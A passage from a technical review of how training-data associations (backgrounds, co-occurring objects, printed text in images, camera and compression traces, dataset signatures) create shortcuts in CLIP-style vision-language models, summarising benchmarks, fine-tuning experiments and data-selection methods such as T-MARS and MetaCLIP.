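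Chance probably contributed to the result for some classes, but it can't explain most of it, because models that weren't used to select the backgrounds also did worse on the hard group. The selecting model recognized 84.5% of beavers in water and 67.0% on grass, while a ViT-B/16 trained on the same LAION pairs recognized 75.7% in water and 85.0% on grass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such classes may reflect peculiarities of the selecting model. It would be more neutral to choose the backgrounds from counts in the training data before running any model on the photographs.

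### Did the background cause the error?

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, object that a drop in accuracy does not prove that a model relies on the background. The flamingos in CounterAnimal's two groups differ in pose as well as surroundings, and many errors come from confusing similar species, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. A correct answer can also depend on the background, as when CLIP recognizes a water ouzel, a small river bird, by the water around it.

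They developed a way to measure which regions of an image CLIP uses. It groups the image's patches into clusters with similar features, so that the bird might form one cluster and the water another. It then blocks the model from using one cluster at a time and records how far the similarity between image and caption falls. If s is the original similarity and sₖ the similarity without cluster k, the importance of that cluster is

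wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

Suppose the similarity to "water ouzel" is 0.30. Blocking the bird lowers it to 0.28, blocking the water lowers it to 0.22, and blocking anything else has no effect. The bird's importance is then 0.02 / 0.10 = 20%, and the water's is 80%.

To classify errors, Agarwal and colleagues computed these maps for the class that CLIP had wrongly predicted. They used a segmentation model to outline the foreground and called an error background-driven if the important regions overlapped mainly with the background. For the other errors, they used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check whether the predicted and true classes look alike.

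A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a rise of 14.5 percentage points. Background-driven errors occurred in 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so by this measure they account for only 1.4 points of the rise. They made up 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, while confusions between similar classes made up about 60% of all errors.

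This method probably underestimates the effect of the background, because it measures what contributes to one caption's score, while classification depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose a jaguar's body contributes 0.25 to the score for "jaguar" and 0.24 to the score for "cheetah", and the grass around it adds 0.02 to "cheetah" only. The model predicts "cheetah" by 0.26 to 0.25. Because the animal accounts for 92% of the winning score, the error would be counted as a confusion between similar species, even though the prediction would have been right without the grass. A shortcut is most likely to change the prediction when two classes look alike. The true effect probably lies between the region measure, which understates reliance on backgrounds, and the accuracy drop, which overstates it.

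### The same object on twenty backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues also built a replacement benchmark, COVAR (Controlled Variants). They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture, and used an image-editing model to place each object on the same 20 backgrounds, such as a desert, a snowy landscape and a living room. This produced 33,000 images. They also made 11 altered versions of each, for example with a smaller object or another viewpoint, which brought the total to 396,000.

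This design avoids the Arctic fox problem because the object should stay the same when the background changes. Every class also has the same mix of backgrounds, so the background carries no information about the class.

With the new backgrounds, the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 23.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet images. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels. On images with a railway track, CLIP often predicted a locomotive or a bullet train even when the object was unrelated to trains. Some of the drop may come from the editing itself, since the comparison is with unedited photographs and an edited image, such as one of a submarine in a living room, can be unusual in several ways.

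Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models and reported background-driven errors as a share of all errors. The table shows these errors as a percentage of images, calculated by multiplying each share by the error rate.

| CLIP model | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven errors | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ViT-B/32 | 47.9 | 7.3 | 22.1 | 29.8 |
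| OpenAI, ViT-L/14 | 56.5 | 7.4 | 28.3 | 21.6 |
| LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 | 59.7 | 6.8 | 30.1 | 24.8 |
| DataComp, ViT-B/32 | 55.8 | 10.4 | 24.2 | 38.4 |
| DataComp, ViT-L/14 | 62.2 | 5.9 | 32.6 | 20.4 |

Shrinking the object had a much larger effect than the choice of training data. When the object fills less of the image, the model has less evidence about it and relies more on the background. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that carefully selected data such as DataComp reduce reliance on the background, but their figures only partly support this. The DataComp model has the fewest background-driven errors among the three large models, by one or two points, but the small DataComp model has more than OpenAI's.

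### Counting words that appear together

For co-occurring objects, captions offer a cheap way to measure associations in the training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [ p(c₁, c₂) / ( p(c₁) p(c₂) ) ]

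Suppose a million captions include 2,000 with the word "broom" and 5,000 with "bucket". If the words were unrelated, about 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.005 = 10 captions would contain both. If 80 do, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(80/10) = 2.08. If "violin" also occurs in 5,000 captions but appears with "broom" in only two, the PMI of that pair is log(2/10) = −1.61. Without the logarithm, PMI is the ratio P(bucket | broom) / P(bucket), which has the same form as the factor that defines a spurious correlation in *Change is Hard*. Dividing by each word's own frequency matters because CLIP is also less accurate on rare concepts, as Udandarao and colleagues showed.

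Qu and Xie counted 21,718 words in LAION-400M's captions. They chose 200,000 word pairs that covered the whole range of PMI, each combining a word for an ImageNet class with another word. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator made an image from the caption. They then used a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to classify each image by ImageNet class.

Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so a correlation this high must describe averages over many images. It shows that accuracy rises consistently with PMI, but the 14-point gap better shows by how much. With a much larger CLIP model trained on the same pairs, the gap fell only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

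An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to CLIP. Qu and Xie's second test reduces this problem by using real ImageNet photographs and pasting in a picture of another object, at most a tenth of the image's size. The main object came from a real photograph, so the generator can't have distorted it. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75, and accuracy was about 10 points lower for the least associated objects than for the most associated ones. However, some pasted objects may distract a model more than others for reasons other than their PMI.

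These experiments alter the test images but not the training data. They show that a second object shifts CLIP's answer in the direction that the captions' word counts predict, but they don't test whether changing those counts would change the model.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP on retrieval, which is finding the right image for a caption, or the right caption for an image, among the examples in Flickr-1K or COCO-5K. For each training corpus, they kept the test examples whose objects had all appeared in that corpus, but never all in the same image-text pair. They identified the objects in each training pair using Udandarao and colleagues' method.

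They summarized the frequencies f of an example's n objects by the geometric mean:

f_avg = ( f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ )^(1/n)

Two objects with 100 and 10,000 training pairs have a geometric mean of 1,000. Using this mean assumes that the model recognizes each object independently, so the chance of recognizing both is the product of the separate chances, and one rare object can lower the chance for the whole combination.

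CLIP placed the right answer among its top ten more often when the individual objects were more frequent. This held for models trained on Conceptual Captions, YFCC, LAION-400M and a synthetic corpus. CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for images, but slightly worse on new ones when searching for captions.

Qu and Xie's results seem to suggest that CLIP should struggle with combinations it has never seen, but several differences between the studies make the results compatible:

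- In retrieval, every object in the caption helps to find the right image, and a model may succeed by recognizing just one of them. In Qu and Xie's test, only one object is the right answer and the other may mislead the model.
- Wiedemer and colleagues count a combination as new if all its objects never occurred together. An image with five objects can be new even if every pair among them is common. This helps to explain why 89–98% of the examples in the caption search counted as new.
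- Their test images are real photographs of plausible scenes. Qu and Xie deliberately included unlikely pairs.

The two effects can also operate at the same time. Suppose two words each occur in 1,000 of a million captions but never together. Chance alone would produce about one shared caption, so finding none is unremarkable. If each word occurs in 10,000 captions, chance would produce about 100 shared captions, so finding none is much stronger evidence that the objects rarely appear together, and the PMI is much lower. Among pairs that never occurred together, those with more frequent objects therefore have lower PMI. Retrieval still improved with frequency, so for this task the benefit of many examples of each object must outweigh any harm from an unusual combination.

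Qu and Xie's gap shows a penalty in classification that can reach 10 to 14 points at the extremes. Balancing how often single objects appear, as Wiedemer and colleagues recommend, would help with rare objects but leave this penalty in place.

### Newer vision-language models

Many newer systems answer questions about pictures by connecting an image encoder to a large language model. Qu and Xie tested one of them, LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder. With an encoder trained on LAION-400M, its accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks was 15 points higher when the words in the question and answer had high PMI than when they had low PMI. With OpenAI's encoder, the gaps were 10 and 13 points, even though the word counts used to calculate PMI came from LAION. The encoder may not be the only cause, because the language model has its own training data and questions about common combinations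 may be easier.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading associations in GPT-4o's errors. The model answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human annotators agreed on 194. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points higher without the feature.

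Co-occurring objects account for 33.1% of the 124 cases. For example, a model may describe a walking person as skiing because the person is carrying ski poles. The researchers tested 15 models on the original questions, the generated images with the misleading feature, and ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of these models.

| Model | Original questions | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
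|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

This benchmark has the same selection problem as CounterAnimal. GPT-4o's score on the original questions is low because they were chosen from questions it had got wrong. The scores of o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are better evidence, because these models were not used to find the errors or make the final selection. They scored below chance on the original questions, which suggests that different models tend to give the same wrong answers. Some of the gap between these scores and those on ordinary questions must still come from choosing difficult cases. The newest models tested, o3 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025 and are several generations behind those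 of late 2026.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) avoid selecting by failure in *SPELUNKA*, a method that looks for associations without needing right answers. It starts with a set of images of one thing, such as people, and ranks them by how well a model thinks they match a query. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts features from the descriptions. The method then compares each feature's share among the top-ranked images with its share among all of them:

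Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

AIMv2, an image-text model from Apple, over-represented smiling people when it ranked a collection of face photographs for the query "person". Their share was 12.3 percentage points higher among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection. Parent and colleagues also tested several CLIP models and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP with a different loss, and repeated the query on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections, so most come from the models rather than from one set of test images.

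Errors by the captioning model can shrink a measured difference without reversing it. If the model mentions a feature in 80% of the images that have it and 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points appears as (0.80 − 0.10) × 20 = 14 points. This assumes the error rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest. The method finds associations in encoders newer than the original CLIP, but it doesn't trace them to the training data.

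### Experiments that changed the training data

To explain how an association in the training data becomes an error, Wang and colleagues analysed a version of Xue and colleagues' simplified CLIP model in which the background feature has an average size of μ instead of 1. As before, σ² is the variance of the animal's own feature, and p is the probability that the background matches the animal in training. When the background is the wrong one and its feature varies little, the error rate is at least approximately

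1 − Φ(κ), where κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / ( σ(1 + σ²) )

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and p close to 1, the lower bound on the error rate is 31% for a background feature of size μ = 1, 50% for μ = 1.5 and 69% for μ = 2. The 31% figure agrees with the 69% accuracy in Xue and colleagues' example with full captions. A sufficiently prominent background can therefore cancel the benefit of the extra weight that the contrastive loss puts on the animal's own feature.

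Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP models on images of objects from nine classes against coloured backgrounds. Each class was assigned a colour, and 80% of the training images showed the object on its class's colour. In the test, each object appeared on colours assigned to other classes. The table shows the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 in per cent.

| Training | Same colours as in training | Changed colours |
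|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Contrastive loss, captions name the object | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| Contrastive loss, captions name the object and colour | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Class labels | 94.8 | 1.3 |

The association in the fine-tuning data clearly caused the failure, since the same model was almost unaffected by the change of colours before fine-tuning. Naming the background in the caption did not help. But the captions followed a fixed template, so the experiment doesn't test the varied descriptions that Xue and colleagues expect to weaken shortcuts. The colours were also simpler and more uniform than natural backgrounds.

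Qu and Xie instead changed the training data to weaken an association. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet photographs with other objects pasted in. On new pasted images, the accuracy gap between high and low PMI fell from 10 points to 1. But on the fully generated images, the relation between PMI and accuracy was almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. The model had apparently learned to ignore pasted objects without becoming less sensitive to unusual combinations in general.

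In SpuriVerse, fine-tuning improved accuracy on new types of association but reduced it on ordinary questions. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained two models on generated images with misleading features and tested them on types of association that were not in the training set. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama 3.2 11B and from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen.

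These results suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions. Another explanation is that the fine-tuned models learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong in nearly every training example. This would also raise scores on misleading questions and lower them on ordinary ones.

All three experiments changed the fine-tuning data of models already pretrained on large corpora. They show that an association in that data can create a shortcut in CLIP and that counterexamples can weaken one, but they don't show how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from the backgrounds in LAION. To measure that, researchers would have to train CLIP from scratch on corpora that contain the same number of polar bears and differ only in how many of them stand on snow.

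## Printed text, camera traces and signs of the data source

Besides backgrounds and other objects in the scene, a model can match images with captions through features unrelated to the pictured object, such as words printed across the image, file compression or traces of the source website. Unlike the background studies, experiments on printed text and camera settings have trained CLIP from scratch on subsets of the data chosen to differ in the feature being studied.

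### Captions that repeat printed words

The caption of a book cover is often the title of the book. A model can then find the right caption by reading the title, without learning what any object looks like. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* measured how common this is in LAION-2B, a release of LAION with two billion English pairs. The researchers ran a text-recognition model on the images and calculated an overlap for each pair:

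overlap = caption words that also appear in the image / all words in the caption

If a bottle's label reads "vintage" and the caption is "vintage wine", the overlap is 50%. A *parrot caption* is any caption with an overlap above zero.

About 55% of the images contain printed text, and a third of all images share at least one word with their caption. Over the whole dataset, 15.4% of caption words appear in the image with exactly the same spelling, rising to 30.5% with fuzzy matching, which allows small spelling differences. Fuzzy matching can catch words that the recognition model misspelled, which exact matching misses, but it may also count some words that are merely similar.

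Reading printed text is especially useful under the contrastive loss because a printed title can identify a single caption, while a drawing style or a background usually only narrows the choice. Suppose a batch of 32,768 pairs includes 1,000 book covers. A model that only recognizes that an image shows a book must still choose among 1,000 captions, which leaves a loss of log 1,000 = 6.9 on those pairs. Reading the title can bring the loss close to zero.

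### Training with and without printed text

To test the effect on learning, the researchers trained CLIP models on LAION-2B subsets of 3 million or 12 million pairs. The table gives the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of models with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Training images | 3M pairs | 12M pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4 | 36.0 |
| Without printed text | 22.8 | 40.9 |
| All with printed text | 7.1 | 12.9 |

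The model trained on 12 million images with printed text was less accurate than the one trained on 3 million random images. Printed text lowered accuracy much less when it appeared in its natural proportion. More than half of the images in a random sample have printed text, but replacing them with text-free images raised accuracy by only 2.4 points with 3 million images and 4.9 points with 12 million.

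Further subsets of 3 million pairs contained only images with printed text, but differed in how much of the caption appeared in the image. When no caption word appeared in the image, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the random sample's 20.4%. It fell to 3.1% when at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the image, and to 1.2% when all of them did. Printed text therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little when the caption doesn't repeat it.

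These subsets are the same size but contain different mixes of classes. Images with parrot captions include many book covers, posters and slides, and probably few of the animals that make up much of ImageNet. Their captions also tend to be shorter when the overlap is high. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from missing classes or shorter captions rather than from a reading shortcut.

Test images that show only a word on a blank background provide better evidence for the shortcut. Models trained on images with text matched these images to the printed word more strongly than models trained on random or text-free samples did. On a separate set of LAION images, models trained with more parrot captions also gave higher scores to pairs with parrot captions and lower scores to pairs without printed text.

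### How a filter can favour printed text

If the CLIP model that filtered LAION gave higher scores to images with printed text, LAION-2B's minimum score of 0.28 would have let in more parrot captions, which repeat the text shown in the image. A new model trained on the dataset would then have more chances to learn to read, and might score such images even higher if it were used to filter the next dataset.

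The evidence for the selection step is strong. Images with printed text had an average CLIP score of 0.336, compared with 0.322 for images without it. When the researchers painted over all the text, the average for the images with text fell to 0.297. When they instead painted over areas whose shapes were taken from other images, it fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the text.

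The researchers also selected training pairs by how much their CLIP scores depended on printed text. A subset of 3 million pairs whose scores fell by at least 0.3 without the text had an average score of 0.376, but a ResNet-50 trained on it reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose scores rose without the text had a lower average score, 0.319, but training on them gave 18.1% accuracy. Selecting the highest-scoring pairs can therefore favour some of the least useful ones.

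Repeated filtering may strengthen the bias, but this is less certain. On the images of single words, the average similarity between image and word was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION-2B. Conceptual Captions 12M, whose creators did not filter with CLIP, has an exact overlap of 6.2%, less than half of LAION-2B's. Both comparisons are consistent with this effect, but the corpora also differ in size and cleaning rules. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs scored 0.338, higher than OpenAI's model, so CLIP can learn to recognize printed words from unfiltered web captions alone. Raw similarities from different models are also only roughly comparable.

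### Masking the text before scoring

Removing every image with text would discard useful pictures, such as a photo of a wine bottle with a label. *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined 500 LAION pairs by hand to see how often this would happen. In 20.7% of the pairs, the printed text was the only thing that matched the caption. In another 19.1%, both the text and the pictured object matched.

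Their method, T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring), is meant to remove only the first group. A detection model finds the areas with text, and the method fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores how well the masked image matches the original caption. In the LAION experiments, Maini and colleagues kept the highest-scoring half of the pairs and trained on the unmasked images.

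The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 models trained on selections from 64 million LAION pairs. Training used the same total number of samples for every selection method, so a model with half as many pairs went through them twice. "Text match" removes images whose printed text shares at least five consecutive characters with the caption.

| Selection | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted test sets | Retrieval |
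|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond LAION's own | 100% | 26.3 | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| Highest CLIP scores, unmasked | 50% | 25.7 | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| Text match | 86% | 29.1 | 24.9 | 25.8 |
| T-MARS | 50% | 32.5 | 27.5 | 25.0 |

The two selections by CLIP score keep the same number of pairs and differ only in whether text in the images was masked before scoring. Masking raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.8 points. On DataComp's 128-million-pair pool, T-MARS reached 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for ordinary selection by CLIP score and 17.6% for no selection. The training budgets were equal, but they exclude the computation needed to find the text and score the pairs. Maini and colleagues estimate that finding text takes about a tenth of the computation needed to read it, which the text-match method has to do.

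T-MARS made the models more accurate, but there is little sign that it made them more robust than other models of similar accuracy. With a pool of 32 million pairs, models trained with it reached 26.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 22.8% on the shifted test sets. Models trained on all 64 million pairs without further selection did almost the same, with 26.3% and 23.2%, but needed twice as much training.

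The method also discards useful images. Of the 500 pairs that Maini and colleagues had sorted by hand, it removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched, but also 76 of the 234 that had a matching object and no text, and 50 of the 96 in which both matched.

A smaller experiment suggests why the trade can still be worthwhile. Maini and colleagues added different types of artificial pairs to 180,000 pairs from ImageNet-Captions and kept the number of training steps constant. Pairs whose object matched the caption were about equally useful with or without printed text. Each pair in which only the text matched did about as much harm as a pair with the wrong caption, and more than three times as much harm as a useful pair did good. The researchers made these pairs by printing captions on unrelated pictures, so the model also learned from a mismatched object. A real book cover may be less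 harmful because it often shows no competing object.

Some tasks require a model to read printed text in images, so whether that text is a spurious feature depends on how the model is used. *Parrot Captions* pretrained BLIP, a captioning model that can also answer questions about images, on 3 million pairs from different subsets, then fine-tuned it for each task. Pretraining on text-free images instead of a random sample lowered accuracy on questions about printed text from 15.4% to 13.7%. The success rate at finding the right image for a caption that mentions printed text fell from 56.3% to 31.8%. On ordinary photographs from COCO, the success rate at finding the right image rose slightly, from 48.9% to 50.0%.

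### Camera and processing traces

Image files also contain patterns that people seldom notice. JPEG compression leaves small distortions, resizing changes fine detail, and lenses and sensors affect sharpness and noise. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 image encoders record such traces. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict, from a picture's feature vector alone, how the picture was taken or processed.

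Encoders trained with captions, such as CLIP and SigLIP, retained the most information about how images had been processed. Ramos and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures in known ways and, using some of these encoders, predicted the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy. The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to predict.

Camera settings are harder to test because they often go with particular subjects. A long lens, for example, often means a picture of a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph, which removed nearly all information about the subject, and used different photographers for training and testing. Every encoder trained with captions still allowed the camera's maker to be identified with more than 20% accuracy, and some allowed more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine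 makers. The encoders' features also contained information about the camera model, exposure, aperture, light sensitivity and focal length.

Recording a trace does no harm by itself. To find out when it does harm, Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours, giving each test image the most common label among the training images with the most similar features. They compared two extreme arrangements. In one, only training images of the right class had the same processing as the test image, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. For a heavily compressed picture of a cat, the second arrangement would include lightly compressed cats and heavily compressed dogs.

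Accuracy rose in the first arrangement and fell in the second, most of all for encoders trained with captions. When processing was assigned at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when processing was uniform. The harm therefore depends mainly on whether the trace points to a wrong class.

Cameras had a similar effect in a retrieval test. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other camera's photograph of the same subject among photographs of other subjects. One model was otherwise nearly perfect, but its success rate fell below 85% when the photographs of other subjects came from the same type of camera as the query.

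### Why encoders learn these traces

Ramos and colleagues did not identify why encoders learn these traces, partly because many encoders were trained on private data. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) later proposed in *Invisible Shortcuts* that this happens because the traces correlate with labels or captions. They measured these correlations with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two categorical variables are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other.

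In ImageNet's training set, V between class and JPEG settings is only 0.047. To test stronger links, Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 combinations of JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each class. They recompressed a share p of the images with their class's combination and the rest with a random one. At p = 50%, a class's combination appears in about 0.50 + 0.50/22 = 52% of its images, while any one combination appears in about 1/22 = 4.5% of the whole dataset. The factor P(a | y) / P(a), which defines a spurious correlation, is therefore about 11.5.

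As p increased, linking class more strongly to JPEG compression, ResNet-50 classifiers encoded more information about compression and relied on it more in their predictions. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link. The classifiers also encoded more information about resizing, camera maker and aperture, although the experiment varied only compression. They had apparently learned to use fine image detail in general.

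The experiment shows that a hidden trace can become a shortcut, but most of the correlations it tested were far stronger than natural ones. Cramér's V roughly equals p in this design, so ImageNet's natural value is about half of what p = 10% would produce. Weak correlations caused no noticeable drop in accuracy.

Captions can create the same link without mentioning cameras. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million images with camera data from Re-LAION-2B, a cleaned release of LAION, and sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens had different exposure times. A model that detects a long lens can therefore rule out some captions.

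They then trained CLIP models from scratch on three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample. To strengthen the link in the second, they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. To weaken it in the third, they made topics equally common within each combination. Cramér's V was 0.255 in the random sample, 0.396 in the second subset and 0.166 in the third.

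Predictions from models trained on the strong subset consistently depended more on processing and camera type, while those from models trained on the weak subset usually depended on them less. Models trained on the weak subset were also the most accurate on ImageNet, and those trained on the strong subset were the least accurate. The accuracy of a classifier predicting camera settings from the features showed no clear trend.

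This is a direct test of class distribution shift in CLIP training at a fixed size, because the subsets differ in which topics go with which camera settings. It is evidence that the training data affects how sensitive the models are to camera traces. The cause of the difference in ImageNet accuracy is less certain, because selecting by topic also changed the overall mix of topics, although the common ones stayed common in all three subsets.

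Randomly changing the colour of training images, converting them to grey and blurring them roughly halved the influence of compression and camera type on an ImageNet classifier. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Some of this gain may have come not from ignoring camera traces but from relying less on colour and fine texture, which sketches lack, because the alterations also discourage that.

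### Telling datasets apart

Websites and dataset creators also differ in how they process images and which subjects they collect. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether a neural network could tell which dataset an image came from. They trained it on a million images each from YFCC, Conceptual Captions 12M and DataComp, and tested it on new images. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Twenty people with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

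A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. When Liu and He instead drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC, a network could memorize the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. The high accuracy on the real datasets must therefore come from differences between them.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) repeated the experiment after removing most of the information from each image. They trained a new classifier for each type of altered image, using a shorter training run than Liu and He did.

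| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Depth map, showing only distances | 73.1 |
| One-sentence caption from a captioning model | 63.8 |
| Pixels shuffled in the same order for every image | 58.5 |
| Pixels shuffled in a new random order for each image | 52.2 |
| Average colour | 48.5 |

Randomly shuffling an image's pixels preserves its colours but not its shapes, so the differences that remain between the sources are in colour. YFCC's images, for example, are darker on average. The results for depth maps and captions suggest that the sources also differ in content. YFCC has more outdoor scenes, while Conceptual Captions and DataComp have more household items, products and digital graphics.

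Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that classifiers mostly detect the original size of an image. The three datasets have different typical sizes, and resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces of the original size. They gave a trained classifier 1,000 artificial textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and it assigned 808 to DataComp. It assigned 510 of 1,000 textures of 640 by 640 pixels to Conceptual Captions, where that size is common. Shrinking all images to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them reduced accuracy on real images from 84.2% to 70.9%.

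To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. Even when clusters were matched to datasets as well as possible, only 47.0% of the images fell in the cluster matched to their own dataset. They conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than earlier work had suggested.

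The textures are good evidence that image size matters, but the clustering probably understates differences in content. Clusters follow the largest differences among images, such as people versus landscapes, and these may not match the sources even if one source has many more landscapes. Image size can't easily explain the 63.8% accuracy Zeng and colleagues got from captions, because their classifier received only words. Image size and content therefore both seem to contribute to a source's *signature*, the features that reveal where an image came from.

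### How a source's signature could become a shortcut

As with drawing styles, a source's signature predicts the class only if class proportions differ between the sources. Suppose a photo-sharing site supplies 900 pictures of bicycles and 100 of mugs, while a group of online shops supplies 100 of bicycles and 900 of mugs. The pool has 1,000 pictures of each object. If a model identifies the source correctly in 85% of both groups, an image that seems to come from the photo site shows a bicycle with probability

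0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

Now suppose someone uploads a picture of a mug to the photo site, and the visible shape alone makes "mug" 70% likely. Adding the evidence from the signature changes this to

0.70 × 0.22 / (0.70 × 0.22 + 0.30 × 0.78) = 0.40

so the model answers "bicycle". Here, though, both sources can consist entirely of photographs, and the signature may be invisible to people.

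It is still an inference that CLIP uses the source signature to recognize objects. The dataset-identification experiments trained networks to identify the source, so they show only that the signature is available. However, an encoder can learn the signature without source labels. Liu and He trained one on the three datasets without labels or captions, and a linear classifier could still predict the source from the encoder's features with 78.4% accuracy.

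Stojnić and colleagues provide the closest evidence that such a signature could affect classification. When they resized ImageNet's training images by amounts that depended on the class, classifiers became more sensitive to resizing. Resizing is one of the traces that distinguish web datasets from each other. Their LAION experiment showed a similar effect of camera settings in CLIP. Neither experiment pooled images from separate sources.

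The mixtures of YFCC and LAION in Nguyen and colleagues' six-source study probably contained such a shortcut. Liu and He's network identified whether an image came from YFCC, Conceptual Captions or LAION with 85.0% accuracy, and YFCC's outdoor scenes suggest that its mix of classes differs from that of LAION's general web images. It is unknown whether the shortcut contributed to the dilution in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

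## Selecting and balancing pairs at a fixed budget

Researchers change the composition of training data to study its effects, and developers change it to get a better model from a limited number of pairs or training steps. Developers mostly limit how often common concepts appear, or score the pairs and keep the highest-scoring ones. Either approach alters class frequencies, so it could weaken a shortcut, leave it in place or create a new one.

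### Capping common concepts

OpenAI built its private dataset by searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms, taking up to 20,000 pairs per term. It published few other details. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the procedure and called it MetaCLIP. Their list also has 500,000 entries, drawn from the lexical database WordNet and from Wikipedia's words, word pairs and article titles. They kept pairs from Common Crawl whose captions contained at least one entry, which was about half of the English pairs. This left 1.6 billion pairs with an average of 3.5 matches each.

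The matches were very uneven. About 114,000 entries had none, while 16,000 entries had more than 20,000 each and accounted for about 95% of the total. MetaCLIP reduces this imbalance with a cap t. If n(c) pairs match concept c, each of them is selected for that concept with probability

p(c) = min(1, t / n(c))

The table applies a cap of 20,000 to three concepts with invented counts.

| Concept | Matching pairs | Selection probability | Expected selections |
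|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2,000,000 | 1% | 20,000 |
| Sketch | 40,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
| Okapi | 5,000 | 100% | 5,000 |

Dogs had 400 times as many pairs as okapis and now have four times as many selections. A caption that matches several concepts gets a separate draw for each, and one success is enough to keep the pair:

P(keep) = 1 − Π (1 − p(c)), over all matching concepts c

The caption "sketch of a dog" has a 50.5% chance of being kept (1 − 0.99 × 0.50), compared with 1% for a caption that matches only "dog".

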